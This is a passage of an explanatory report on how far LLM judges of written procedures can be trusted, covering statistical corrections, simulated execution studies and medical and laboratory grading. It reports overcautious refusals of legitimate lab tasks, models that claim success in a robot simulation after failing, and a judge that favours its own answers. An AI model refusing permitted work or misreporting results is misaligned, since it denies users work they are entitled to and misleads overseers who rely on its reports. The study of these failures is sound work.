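The raw scores put the wrong model ahead, with a seemingly conclusive interval. The shared correction increases the error because it divides the wrong difference by a J of about 0.38. Using separate error rates removes the false certainty but makes the interval too wide to be useful. The second judge, Gemma 4 31B, also put the wrong model ahead, both in its raw scores and after either correction.

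In mathematics, the true difference between the two models was only 0.3 points, and the judges' J values were higher and more similar. Qwen still led by about four points in the raw scores from both judges, and the intervals excluded zero. Fiedler recommends checking whether J differs between the compared models, but here the check did not reveal a problem, because the intervals for the difference in J included zero.

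How2Judge's average J of 0.61 is much better than the values in the biology test, so errors this large are unlikely in How2Everything. The mathematics result is more relevant because it shows that even a reasonably good judge can score equal models a few points apart, and the best models on procedures differ by only a few points.

One remedy is to estimate error rates separately for different groups of outputs. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds a judge's error rates into the estimate and lets them vary between groups. For procedures, the groups could be model families, topics or lengths, but each additional group needs its own labels. Errors can be concentrated in a few items, as in Zhu's test of a judge on science answers, where five of the 130 checklist items accounted for 25 of the 85 errors.

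### Correcting many verdicts with a few labels

Prediction-powered inference is a way to combine a small set of trusted labels with a large set of judge verdicts. It doesn't require the judge's error rates to be the same for every model, because the labels come from the plans of the model under evaluation. People label a random sample of these plans, and the judge scores all of them, including the labeled ones. The estimate starts from the people's pass rate and adjusts it if the judge's verdicts suggest that the sample was unusually hard or easy:

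$$\hat p=\bar Y_{\text{sample}}+\lambda\left(\bar J_{\text{all}}-\bar J_{\text{sample}}\right)$$

Here Ȳ is the share of plans that people pass, J̄ is the share that the judge passes, and λ controls how much weight the judge's verdicts receive.

Suppose a judge passes 68% of a model's 7,000 plans. People label 200 of them and pass 76%, while the judge passes 66% of the same 200. The judge's pass rate is two points lower on the sample than on the full set, so the sample's tasks are probably slightly harder than average. With λ at 1, the estimate is 76 + 2, or 78%. With λ at 0.5, it is 76 + 1, or 77%.

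The judge in this example is far too strict, but this doesn't bias the estimate, because the strictness affects both of the judge's scores and cancels when one is subtracted from the other. A version called PPI++ chooses λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. The more closely the judge's verdicts follow the human labels, the larger λ becomes. If they are unrelated, λ is close to 0 and the estimate relies on the human labels alone. A useless judge therefore wastes money but doesn't distort the result, whereas in the Rogan–Gladen formula a J near 0 makes the estimate extremely unstable.

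With How2Judge's error rates, the best λ for this example is about 0.5. The 200 labels alone would give a margin of 5.9 points, and adding the judge's verdicts reduces it to 4.9. That is half the 10-point margin that the Rogan–Gladen correction gives for GPT-5 with the same number of labels. But the labels apply to only one model, so each new model needs its own. The difference between two models estimated this way would still have a margin of about seven points.

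Fiedler's results also favor PPI++. In mathematics, its estimates were within one point of zero, and all of its intervals included the true difference. In biology, only PPI++ put the right model, Gemma, ahead, but it estimated the lead at 13 to 15 points instead of 4.8, and three of its four intervals missed the true value. Fiedler concludes that researchers should treat all estimates with caution when a judge is this poor, and weaken their claims instead of choosing whichever method gives the most favorable result.

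### How many labels a judge can save

How much the judge helps in this method depends on ρ, the correlation between its verdicts and the trusted labels. If the judge scores many more plans than people label, n labels combined with its verdicts are as informative as n / (1 − ρ²) labels alone. How2Judge's verdicts correlate at 0.61 with the human majority on the validation plans, so 200 labels combined with them are as informative as roughly 320 alone.

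In *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) prove that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no method of correcting the judge's bias can reduce the number of labels needed by more than half.

To see where the ceiling comes from, suppose a model writes 90 sound plans and 10 flawed ones, and the judge is wrong on 10 of the 100. In the best case, the judge fails all 10 flawed plans and wrongly fails 10 sound ones, so only half of the 20 failed plans are flawed. Even then, ρ² is only 0.44, and each label is worth 1.8. Both values are lower if some of the 10 errors are missed flaws. As the model improves, flawed plans become rare compared with the judge's mistakes, so a failing verdict provides less information.

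In experiments, Dorner and colleagues found even smaller savings than this limit allows. The published error rates for judges of procedures also suggest small savings. StepEval is wrong on 17.5% of the validation plans. If GPT-5.6 Sol's true rate were 92%, only 8% of its plans would fail, less than half the judge's error rate. With StepEval's average error rates, 200 labels on this model's plans combined with the judge's scores would then give about as precise an estimate as 250 labels alone. The exact figure is doubtful because these error rates probably don't hold for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the gain would be modest.

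A judge of procedures can be more accurate than the model it judges because it has the reference in front of it. Qwen3 8B, the model from which Chang and colleagues made How2Judge, passes on only about 35% of the tasks when it writes plans itself, but agrees with people on 80.5% of verdicts after training as a judge. The limit applies only when the judge errs at least as often as the model fails. For a model whose plans are sound half the time, a judge that was right on 95% of sound and flawed plans alike would make each human label worth about five labels without the judge. Judges can therefore save a lot of human work on weak and average models, but little on the strongest models, which developers most need to evaluate.

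### What a careful report would include

According to Fiedler, researchers commonly report raw judge scores without a correction or an interval. He recommends that they report the judge's two error rates with intervals, whether they corrected the scores, and, when comparing models, whether the error rates differ between them. Zhu also recommends publishing both error rates, with intervals that allow for errors clustering on particular questions. In his study, the false acceptance rate was 10.4%, with an interval from 5.5% to 15.5%. The interval is this wide despite hundreds of verdicts because they came from only 13 questions.

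How2Everything and StepBench both report the judge's agreement separately for sound and flawed plans, which makes the calculations above possible, but their main results are raw pass rates. A fuller entry for GPT-5 in How2Everything would give a raw pass rate of 68% with a margin of one point, and a corrected rate of 78% with a margin of about 10 points, with a note that the correction uses average error rates because nobody has measured those rates for GPT-5's plans alone.

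### The limit set by the labels

The corrected 78% estimates the share of GPT-5's plans that a majority of three trained readers would pass. The readers used the same references as the judge, and neither the Rogan–Gladen formula nor prediction-powered inference can correct a mistake that both the readers and the judge make.

The share of plans that work could be far from 78%. If 85% of the plans that readers pass would work, and 15% of those they fail, then about 70% of GPT-5's plans would work. If those shares were 60% and 30%, about 53% would work. The 200 labels are equally consistent with both cases.

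Prediction-powered inference works with any kind of label, however. If lawyers labeled a random sample of a model's legal plans, it would estimate the share that lawyers would accept. If people carried out a random sample of a model's recipes, it would estimate the share that succeed. For a model that succeeds half the time, fifty such trials alone would give a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. How much the judge's verdicts could narrow that margin depends on how well they predict the trial results. At a correlation of 0.3, thousands of verdicts would narrow it only about as much as five more trials would.

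## How verdicts on text compare with results in practice

No study has yet carried out a sample of the procedures in How2Everything or StepBench. Both teams compared their judges only with human readers, and Rahmani and colleagues describe their aim as diagnosing how models plan "without executing the proposed steps".

In some other settings, researchers have observed both a verdict on a written procedure and the result of carrying it out. Most of this work uses simulated households, formal puzzles and computer tasks, with a little from laboratories. The error rates don't transfer directly to recipes or repairs, but the differences between settings help explain when the text of a procedure predicts its result well.

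### Household plans in a simulator

In *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners* (2022), Huang, Abbeel and colleagues had early language models plan 88 household tasks, such as getting a glass of milk. Ten people read the plans and judged, yes or no, whether the steps would complete the task. The researchers also ran the plans in VirtualHome, a simulated home with 42 basic actions. A plan counted as executable if the simulator recognized every action and object and each step was possible when its turn came. For example, a character can't take milk out of a closed fridge.

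| Who wrote the plans | Readers rated correct | Ran in the simulator |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 175 billion parameters | 78% | 8% |
| The same model, with each step converted to an allowed action | 66% | 73% |
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion parameters | 29% | 39% |
| People | 70% | 100% |

Readers approved of GPT-3's plans more often than of plans written by people, but hardly any of GPT-3's plans ran in the simulator. Much of this 70-point gap between approval and execution comes from wording. For example, the simulator couldn't match "microwave the chocolate milk" to an action and an object in its lists, although any person would understand the step. When Huang and colleagues replaced each step with the most similar allowed action and gave the model a more relevant example, most of the plans ran. The gap therefore greatly overstates how often readers misjudged the plans themselves.

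The readers made one mistake that is relevant to judges. GPT-2 sometimes answered a task like "Go to sleep" with the single step "Go to bed", and some annotators accepted such plans, probably because they filled in the missing actions without noticing. Whether an omission is critical depends partly on who or what follows the plan. A person who wants milk will open the fridge without being told, but a robot would stop at the closed door.

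A plan can also run without doing what the user asked. Most of the executable plans from the smaller models repeated the example in the prompt, which was for a different task. The simulator accepted every step of these plans, and only the human readers noticed that the plans were useless.

### Judges that have the complete rules

Formal puzzles give a cleaner comparison, because a program such as VAL can determine whether a plan obeys the rules and reaches the goal. In *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati, 2023), one language model wrote block-stacking plans and another checked them, until the checker approved a plan or 15 rounds had passed. VAL found that 45 of the 100 final plans were invalid, and the checker had approved 38 of those.

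*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) measured GPT-4's verdicts on block-stacking plans in the same way, including puzzles with disguised names. *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues, 2025) tested how well GPT-4o and GPT-5 classified plans from PlanBench, a planning benchmark, as valid or invalid. The table gives the error rates in each study. The rates for GPT-4o and GPT-5 are calculated from the published precision and recall. J is again 1 minus the sum of the two error rates.

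| Judge | Plans | False passes | False alarms | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checker model, 2023 | Block stacking, final plans only | 84% | 2% | 0.14 |
| GPT-4, 2024 | Block stacking | 19% | 15% | 0.66 |
| GPT-4, 2024 | Block stacking, disguised names | 0.5% | 97% | 0.02 |
| GPT-4o, 2025 | PlanBench | 3% | 32% | 0.65 |
| GPT-5, 2025 | PlanBench | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.99 |

The second row is less certain than the others because the paper reports 71.8% accuracy for this test, but its error counts imply 82.4%.

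The result for disguised names again shows why raw agreement can mislead. GPT-4 gave the right verdict on 79.6% of these plans, close to How2Judge's 80.5% agreement with people. But 397 of the 500 plans were flawed, and GPT-4 rejected nearly everything, accepting only 3 of the 103 sound plans.

GPT-5 made about two mistakes in every 500 plans, so the older results are a poor guide to what current models can do on this task. The form of the request also matters. In *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 1.5 Pro the preconditions and effects of every action and told it to check its plan one action at a time, keeping track of the state. The model then revised any plan it considered wrong. The share of block-stacking puzzles it solved, as measured by VAL, rose from 49.8% to 89.3%.

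Self-checking helped less on harder problems and with a weaker model. In a delivery puzzle with up to eight packages, the same method raised success only from 18.9% to 32.8%. Gemma 2, a smaller open model, did not improve at block stacking. When Gemini's verdict came from a majority vote over five separate checks, its block-stacking results almost matched those of a version that received VAL's verdicts instead.

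Unlike a judge of how-to procedures, these judges had text that contained everything that determined the outcome: the starting position, the possible actions, and what each action requires and changes. Careful reading could therefore reveal as much about the outcome as carrying out the plan. GPT-5's result is strong evidence that a good model can follow such rules through a sequence of steps. It doesn't show that the same model can predict whether a faucet will leak, because no list of rules covers everything in a kitchen that could affect the result.

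### Repeated attempts

The very high false-pass rate in the 2023 study came partly from the model's weakness and partly from the stopping rule. The process stopped as soon as the checker approved a plan, so every flawed plan it approved became the final plan, while a flawed plan it rejected usually led to another attempt.

A checker that catches most flawed plans can still approve one if a model keeps submitting them. In the later study, GPT-4 passed 18.6% of flawed plans. At that rate, if a model submits a new flawed plan in each of 15 rounds and the verdicts are independent, the chance that the checker approves at least one is 1 − 0.814¹⁵, or about 95%.

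The same applies to anyone who has a chatbot rewrite a repair plan until a judge approves it. With How2Judge's average false-pass rate of 20.4%, three flawed attempts give about a 50% chance of at least one false pass if the errors are independent. They probably aren't, because a rewritten plan often keeps the same flaw and the judge may catch it again. Even so, error rates measured on a single reading don't apply to a plan chosen because it passed.

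### What the text leaves out

Most written procedures say little about the user's starting situation. The invented faucet plan in an earlier section failed because the old valve no longer closed fully, which no reader could have known from the text. Similar failures also occur in simulators, where researchers can trace what went wrong.

*LLM-BabyBench* (2025) follows one failed plan action by action. The model had written the whole sequence in advance, so it got no feedback that a cell in its path was occupied. The plan repeated the blocked action eight more times before changing direction. Once a plan has gone wrong, later actions start from the wrong position, and steps that looked correct in the text no longer make sense.

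Inspecting the current state before acting would prevent some of these failures, but models don't always do it. In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026), four models attempted problems requiring 2 to 30 actions. They missed the goal in most cases, most often because an action's preconditions did not hold. When the agents could choose to inspect the state, they acted without doing so. They also rarely recognized impossible tasks, although the researchers had told them that some might be impossible. The most expensive methods cost up to 20 or 30 times as much without raising average success.

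This is compatible with GPT-5's near-perfect verdicts, because checking a given plan against complete rules is easier than finding a plan that works. The models and puzzles also differed. Together, the two results support the recommendation in *Testing the Planning Claims* to automatically block actions that are impossible in the current state. A person following a how-to procedure usually has to check for such actions by looking.

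Even a model that has just carried out a task can be wrong about the result. In *From Language to Action* (2026), language models controlled a simulated robot and signalled when they had finished. The researchers compared these signals with the actual state of the simulated world. All the models reliably completed the simpler of two tasks, but their success varied on the harder one, and some reported success after failing. Claude 4 Sonnet succeeded in every trial of both tasks but took 30 to 150 seconds per request, which the researchers considered too slow for a robot that must react quickly.

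### Judges that see what happened

Some researchers give the judge a record of the results as well as the plan. *PerceptTwin* (2026) builds a simulation of a real scene, runs the plan in it and gives the judge a list of what changed, such as the distances between objects. If the task is to "prep the veggies", the judge can check whether the plan left both vegetables sliced. The judge is still needed to decide whether the result is what the user wanted, because a plan can satisfy every precondition and the literal goal in a way the user would dislike.

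Judging results is easier than judging plans because it doesn't require predicting anything. In two small tests, judges of results mostly agreed with people. In *D3-Gym* (2026), a collection of tasks in data-driven science, GPT-5.2 and one of the researchers gave the same verdict on 48 of 52 task outputs (kappa 0.85), and all four disagreements were false alarms. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026), people agreed with a judge on 43 of 50 final results of web tasks, and on 41 of 50 checks of whether a single step had its intended effect.

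These rates of 82% to 92% are similar to or somewhat higher than GPT-5's 83% when reading plans in How2Everything, but the samples are too small to establish a difference, and the tasks are not comparable. The absence of false passes in D3-Gym is also limited evidence, because the published figures imply only about 21 flawed outputs. A judge that passed 13% of flawed outputs would still have about a 5% chance of passing none of 21.

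Agreement on the final verdict is also weak evidence that a judge's reasons are right. Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues (2026) point out in *Counsel* that earlier collections, such as AgentRewardBench, compare only the judge's final verdict with a person's. They had judges read records of customer-service and data-analysis agents, flag each step that contained an error and explain the error. Three data scientists, each with more than ten years of experience, then reviewed the flagged steps. The best judge flagged the right place about 88% of the time, but both the place and the explanation were right only about 65% of the time.

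A developer who repairs an agent based on these explanations would often fix the wrong thing. The same may be true of someone revising a procedure, since the human labels in How2Everything support the judge's overall verdict better than its list of failures.

The judges made some of their mistakes because they read each run only up to the step in question, while the reviewers could also see what happened next. In one case, a judge flagged a reasonable intermediate step too early. A judge of a written plan has even less information, because none of the steps have been carried out yet.

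Counsel can't show how many errors the judges missed, because the reviewers looked only at runs in which a judge had flagged at least one step. They did this to save time, and each run still took 20 to 30 minutes. The 88% therefore measures how far to trust a flag and can't be used to assess runs without flags.

### Mistakes in execution checks

Comparing a judge's verdicts with execution results assumes that the execution check is right, which is not always true. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems, checks a model's solutions by running tests on them. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of these problems that models often failed to solve. It found that at least 59.4% of the audited problems had flawed tests that reject correct solutions.

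This is at least 82 problems, or about 16% of the whole set, even if every other test was sound. The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole set, because OpenAI deliberately chose problems that models failed, and a bad test can make a model appear to fail. People had already screened these problems, which is why the name includes "Verified".

Errors like these make a judge look worse than it is. Suppose that 60 of 100 solutions are correct, and that the tests wrongly reject 10 of the correct ones. The tests then fail 50 solutions, of which 40 are incorrect and 10 are correct. A perfect judge passes those 10, so its apparent false-pass rate is 10 out of 50, or 20%.

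Execution checks can also be too lenient. For example, VirtualHome ran plans for the wrong task. τ-bench, the customer-service test used in Counsel, checks whether the final database is correct and whether the agent gave the customer the required information. An agent could in principle break a company rule along the way and still pass.

In other cases the checking program works correctly but receives a faulty description. Ramani and colleagues had GPT-5 judge each plan directly and also translate it into a formal model, which a sound program then checked. GPT-5's direct verdicts were right 99.6% of the time. It produced no usable translation for 6.9% of the plans, and the program's verdict was right for 95.9% of the rest. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 80.4% with direct verdicts to 52.1% with translation, and more than a third of its translations were unusable.

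Adding a formal check therefore made the verdicts worse in this experiment. Some of GPT-5's formal models also passed the check without fully matching the original plan's intent. A formal checker's guarantee covers only the translated plan, so someone still has to read the translation.

This doesn't make execution a worse standard than reading, since developers can inspect a failed test, find the flaw and correct it, as OpenAI's audit shows. But researchers who compare a judge with execution should have people examine the disagreements before they blame the judge for all of them.

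### Laboratory protocols

Biology is a good field for comparing verdicts on text with results, because language models now write protocols and robots can carry out some of the steps. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe a system that does both in *BioMARS 2.0*. They had it write protocols for 47 tasks with each of four language models, and compared them with protocols from FlashRAG, a general tool that also searches the literature. Experts reviewed and confirmed scores for all 376 protocols. The average scores of the BioMARS protocols were 14.5% to 20.9% higher than FlashRAG's, mostly because the protocols were more accurate and more detailed.

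The protocol study evaluated only text. The researchers also had robots grow retinal tissue and tested drugs on such tissue, but in separate studies that can't show whether a protocol with a higher score gives a better result. The scores show that the protocols retained more of the published articles' content, which is useful to a scientist who plans to review the protocols before using them.

The researchers also converted protocol steps into robot commands, which shows how much a short instruction can leave out. One instruction is only to change the medium, the liquid in which the cells grow, every other day. This becomes a series of commands to remove the old medium, add new medium from a particular bottle and return the same dish to the incubator. The text didn't specify how much medium to transfer, so the system left the volume blank. An experienced technician would probably know a suitable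 volume, but a beginner might not realize they had to choose one.

The robot experiments also suggest that results can be sensitive to the concentration of a single ingredient. Two conditions in the last round differed only in that concentration, and scored 0.948 and 0.843 on a scale from 0 to 1. Someone reading the two versions would probably consider both acceptable. Some of the difference may be chance, since the main score combined only the two plates out of three that agreed best. The score is also a proxy, since it measures how closely a photograph resembles those of successful cultures, and the researchers say that it does not directly measure biological function.

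The drug study comes closer to comparing a prediction from text with an outcome. The system searched published evidence and proposed six drugs that might protect retinal tissue from a particular kind of injury. There was evidence that four of the drugs, or compounds closely related to them, act on the receptor involved. The case for the other two rested mainly on evidence about related biological pathways or other diseases.

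In a first screening, two of the four drugs with the stronger case gave better results than no treatment at some doses, as did one of the two with the weaker case. Six drugs are far too few to conclude that the strength of the published evidence is irrelevant, and Qiu and colleagues describe the results as preliminary. A claim that a drug will work is also different from a set of instructions. But the screening does show that a drug can fail in the lab despite a well-supported case on paper, or succeed with a weaker one.

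### A trial with novices

The most direct evidence about people working with a language model comes from a randomized trial by Hong and colleagues (2026). They assigned 153 novices to attempt a series of laboratory tasks with either mid-2025 language models or only the internet. In the group with models, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group.

These percentages correspond to about four and five people, too few to show which kind of help was better for completing the whole sequence. In an analysis planned after the results were in, the researchers estimated that novices with a model were about 1.4 times as successful on a typical task. The interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, which is compatible with anything from a moderate disadvantage to a large benefit. Newer models might also give better help.

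The trial tested whether models help novices, and no judge rated the advice that participants received. Still, more than nine in ten people in both groups failed to complete the sequence, even though they could ask for or look up written instructions. Missing skill may explain many of these failures, but so could poor questions, bad advice or lack of time, and the completion rates alone can't separate these causes.

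Researchers who run another trial like this could also test a judge with little extra work. They could save the instructions each participant followed, have the judge score them afterwards, and compare the verdicts with the results. If participants who followed instructions the judge passed succeeded no more often than the others, its verdicts would be of little use for predicting success, even if they agreed closely with readers' verdicts.

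### When text is a good guide

Evidence from these settings suggests that a procedure's text predicts the outcome well when it describes everything that matters at the start, as in a formal puzzle. It predicts less well when success depends on something hidden, like the condition of a valve, or on physical skill that the writer takes for granted. Narrow tolerances make the text even less predictive, because a small difference in an amount or a time can decide the result without looking like an error.

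The user's ability to recover is just as important, but it has the opposite effect. A person who notices a problem can often correct it, so a procedure with a gap may still succeed. A judge that fails every procedure with such a gap will be too strict for a capable adult but about right for a robot. Users can recover only if they can see the problem in time and reverse the step.

The table below applies these considerations to tasks from earlier sections. The entries are informed guesses, because nobody has measured how well a judge predicts the outcome of any of these procedures.

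| Procedure | What the text can't show | Room for error | If a step goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check how long a Linux computer has been running | Almost nothing | Small, because the command must be exact | An error message appears and the user tries again |
| Turn all-purpose flour into cake flour | Very little | Fairly large | The cook loses a cup of flour or a cake |
| Replace a kitchen faucet | The state of the old valve; how tight a joint should feel | Small at the joints | The leak may be obvious, or may damage the apartment below |
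| Sell a share of an apartment | The law in force; whether a co-owner will object | Small, because a missed deadline can be decisive | The problem may appear a year later and be hard to undo |

A judge's pass is probably good evidence for the Linux command and reasonable evidence for the flour. For the faucet, it mainly shows that no major step is missing. For the apartment, it is weak evidence unless someone has confirmed that the reference reflects current local law. A single pass rate averages over procedures this different, so the same score could correspond to very different success rates depending on the mix of tasks.

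### What a direct test would require

Chang and colleagues present reference procedures from the web as a substitute for execution when it is infeasible. Carrying out all 7,000 procedures is infeasible, but researchers could test a small sample of inexpensive, harmless ones. They could choose 50 plans that the judge passed and 50 that it failed, all for simple cooking, craft or cleaning tasks, and give each to someone who has never done the task. Observers who don't know the verdicts would record whether the person reached the goal and whether the person had to depart from the text to do so.

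If 80% of the passing plans and 50% of the failing ones succeeded, the 30-point difference would have a margin of error of about 18 points. That would show that the verdict has some predictive value, but not precisely how much. The researchers should also have people try the reference procedures for the same tasks. If only 85% of the references worked, the passing plans would be 5 points below the references, rather than 20 points below an assumed 100%.

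A test in which volunteers carry out the procedures would leave out those for which a wrong verdict does the most damage, because researchers would not ask volunteers to try an untested medical treatment or sell their apartments. The results would therefore come from the tasks where the text is likely to be the best guide to whether a procedure works.

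## Where judges fail in medicine, laboratories and other safety-critical work

Most of the evidence that LLM judges of procedures agree with people comes from everyday tasks, where a bad plan usually wastes only time and materials. That agreement may not carry over to medicine or laboratory work, where deciding whether a difference from the reference would make a plan fail often takes knowledge of the subject. The judge compares a plan with a reference in the same way whatever the subject, which is some reason to expect similar agreement, but passing a bad plan in these fields can injure someone.

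How2Everything does not establish whether an LLM judge is reliable in safety-critical work. Chang and colleagues left procedures that require specialized knowledge out of their human study. This was sensible, because the online annotators would have had to guess. GPT-5's 83.0% agreement with the annotators therefore applies only to the remaining procedures, although the judge scores the whole test set, including the health and industrial topics.

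Agreement on specialized procedures could be lower, because the judge has less knowledge of them, or higher, because technical references leave less room for interpretation. Finding out which would require labels from specialists.

### What a pass or fail leaves out

Even if a judge agreed with specialists on every verdict, its pass rate would be a poor measure of danger. The plan for glazed nuts that omits the cooking times gets one fail, and so would a plan for treating a child's fever that omits the maximum daily dose. In a small sample of failed plans, Chang and colleagues found that common faults included unsafe or invalid actions, omissions, contradictions, and missing or wrong quantities, all of which the pass rate combines.

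The judge may also not know, or not use, the fact that makes a step dangerous. Suppose a reference for cleaning a bathroom says to apply an acidic descaler, rinse thoroughly and then use bleach. The rinse protects the user, because acid and bleach together release chlorine gas. Without that fact, a plan that omits the rinse looks like a slightly shorter version of the same method. GPT-5 very likely knows about this hazard, but its prompt discourages using outside knowledge, and many hazards in laboratories and factories are much less familiar.

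Missing warnings are especially hard to detect because a plan without them looks concise. How2Everything's short, single-action steps leave little room for advice such as "stop if the patient becomes drowsy". The reference may also lack the warning, because How2Everything extracted the ordered steps from each web page and probably left out warnings in separate boxes. In that case, the judge can't detect the omission by comparing the plan with the reference.

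Sometimes the safest response is to decline or to send the person to a professional, but a refusal counts as a failure because it contains no usable steps. Chang and colleagues saw occasional refusals, mostly from the most advanced models. If a model refuses 2% of the goals and would have passed on 68% of those, its score drops by about 1.4 percentage points. A model that answered the same requests with dangerous instructions would score at least as well, and higher if the judge passed any of them.

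Some refusals are unwise. *BenchBench-Protocol* (Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested models on adapting published laboratory protocols to new experiments and scored refusals as zero. Gemini 3.6 Flash refused 106 of 1,490 attempts (7.1%) and scored 34.1% overall, but would have averaged about 36.7% without the refusals. Experts had reviewed these tasks as realistic laboratory work, so many of the refusals were probably unnecessary. The paper also reports refusals separately, so readers can distinguish an overcautious model from one that gives poor answers.

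### Four judges and two clinicians

The most detailed medical evidence concerns answers to patients, not procedures, but both can make the error of giving definite advice when an essential fact is missing. Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, took 50 conversations from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of medical conversations, and deleted the second half of the user's last message. A safe answer points out that information is missing, expresses suitable uncertainty or asks a question.

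Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each answered the 50 shortened conversations. The same four models then judged all 200 answers. Two independent clinicians labeled a sample of 50 answers without knowing which model had written them or what the judges had decided. Afrasyab, a physician, also labeled them.

One clinician accepted 52% of the sample and the other accepted 70%. The judges accepted between 66% and 84%. The false-pass rates in the table come from the published error counts.

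| Judge | Answers accepted | False passes, by the stricter clinician's labels | False passes, by the more lenient clinician's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84% | 71% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 80% | 67% | 53% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 72% | 50% | 53% |
| Grok 4.3 | 66% | 38% | 33% |

All these rates are well above the 20% for How2Judge on everyday procedures, although the tasks and judges differ too much for a direct comparison. The rates are also imprecise, because the stricter clinician rejected only 24 answers and the more lenient one only 15.

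Part of the gap reflects disagreement between the clinicians. The more lenient clinician accepted 11 (46%) of the 24 answers that the stricter one rejected, a higher rate than Grok's. By the more lenient clinician's standard, only GPT-5.5 accepted clearly too many answers overall. But this disagreement doesn't explain all of the judges' errors, because the published counts imply that GPT-5.5 accepted at least seven of the 13 answers that both clinicians rejected.

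A researcher could make GPT-5.5's agreement with the two clinicians look good or bad by choosing how to measure it. The model matched at least one clinician on 84% of the answers but both on only 58%. The clinicians agreed with each other on 74%, so that was the highest score any judge could have reached on the stricter measure. An agreement figure from a medical study is hard to interpret unless the researchers explain how they handled cases where the experts disagreed.

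### Why a vote did not solve the problem

Combining several judges did not reliably correct their individual mistakes. Afrasyab tested a rule that accepted an answer only if at least three of the four judges accepted it. The rule still accepted 12 of the 24 answers that the stricter clinician had rejected. Requiring all four judges to agree reduced the number to eight, only one fewer than Grok accepted alone.

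Voting works well when judges make different mistakes, but these judges often made the same ones. All four accepted 31 of the 50 answers, and the stricter clinician rejected about a quarter of those 31. Afrasyab calls the comparison of voting rules exploratory because 50 answers are too few to determine which rule is best.

Lack of medical knowledge is unlikely to be the main cause. The four models answered 92% to 96% of 100 medical exam questions correctly. But when Afrasyab removed the patient's history and added the option "not enough information", they still chose a specific answer 10% to 20% of the time. A model that overlooks missing information when answering may also overlook it when judging someone else's answer. If so, training judges on more medical facts would help less than teaching them to recognize when a response should ask for missing information.

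The deletions were automatic, and some produced poor test cases. Afrasyab found that 14 of the 33 conversations from which the sample was drawn were still answerable, and that seven concerned rewriting or administrative work. When he kept only the clinical cases with an essential fact missing, the judges' average acceptance rate exceeded the human majority's by 29 percentage points, compared with 21 for the whole sample. Poor test cases therefore don't seem to explain the judges' leniency, although Afrasyab sorted the cases himself and was also one of the three people whose ratings determined the majority.

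The judges did better at comparing models. The panel ranked the four models in the same order whichever judge Afrasyab left out. But when GPT-5.5 was the only judge, it ranked itself second, one place higher than the panel did. It accepted 86% of its own answers, while the other three judges accepted 70% of them on average. About 10 points of this gap remain after adjusting for GPT-5.5's general leniency, and with so few conversations, that could still be chance. Chang and colleagues' ranking did not change when they used judges from different companies, so a judge's preference for its own answers may matter more on some tasks than others.

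Content filters also interfered with Afrasyab's grading, and they are likely to interfere with other research on dangerous subjects. When he tried to use GPT-5.5 to grade the unshortened conversations, OpenAI's filter rejected every request, so he had to use an older model. When Grok was the judge, a filter blocked two of the 200 answers. If filters remove the most hazardous cases, the remaining sample can make both the judge and the models look safer than they are.

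### The wider medical evidence

One study with 50 labeled answers can't represent all of medicine. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies published between January 2023 and February 2026. Researchers who compared judges with human experts often found moderate to strong agreement, but it varied substantially between tasks.

The variation is unsurprising because the studies cover very different kinds of work and measure agreement in different ways, including percentages, kappa and correlations. Checking whether a summary matches a patient's notes means comparing two texts, while assessing a treatment recommendation may depend on information missing from both the recommendation and the notes. A hospital that wants to use a judge for discharge instructions should look for a study of discharge instructions, or run one, because an average over all medical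 tasks could be far from the figure for that task.

Afrasyab cites a study by Philipp and colleagues in which language models agreed with physicians about as well as clinicians do but lacked clinical caution. A judge can have high agreement with experts and still be too incautious because most answers in a typical sample are not dangerous, and the judge can match the experts on all of those.

### Biology answers graded with an expert's checklist

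LLM judges' scores have come close to experts' scores in some laboratory studies. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organization RAND, compared language models' scores with those of specialists. It measured error as the average distance between the two scores, as a fraction of the scale's range, so 0 is a perfect match and 1 is the worst possible result.

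In one test, three biologists with doctorates graded 48 answers about advanced biology techniques. GPT-4.1 and three people with at most introductory college biology graded the same answers. Compared with the biologists' grades, GPT-4.1's average error was 0.120 and the nonexperts' was 0.187. Adjusting for differences between individual graders shrank the gap to 1.5 percentage points, which was no longer statistically significant. GPT-4.1 was therefore about as accurate as the nonexperts, and possibly better, at less than a thousandth of the cost.

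The model and the nonexperts both used scoring guides that experts had written, with between 1 and 22 items to check for each question. These lists contained much of the necessary expertise, which helps explain how people who knew little biology could grade the answers fairly well.

The match was even closer in a test of software agents that tried to order a DNA sequence from a supplier. GPT-4.1's error was 0.038, less than a quarter of a point on the scale from 0 to 6. The judge had a log of what each agent had done, so it had to recognize success rather than predict it. However, only one expert graded each log, so the study didn't measure how closely two experts would have agreed.

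The error also depended on the judge and the method. Claude 3.5 Haiku's error on the biology answers fell from 0.263 when it applied the whole scoring guide at once to 0.155 when it checked one item at a time. GPT-4.1 did not improve with this change. More elaborate methods, such as having a model rewrite the scoring guide, often made the scores less accurate. The judges were all older models, so current ones may do better.

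Dev and colleagues measured average error, which is a poor guide to dangerous mistakes. An average error of 0.125 over 48 answers could mean that every score is off by an eighth of the scale, or that 42 scores are perfect and six worthless answers received full marks. A developer could tolerate the small errors, but one of those six answers might contain an instruction that causes an accident.

### Experts check the scores of repaired protocols

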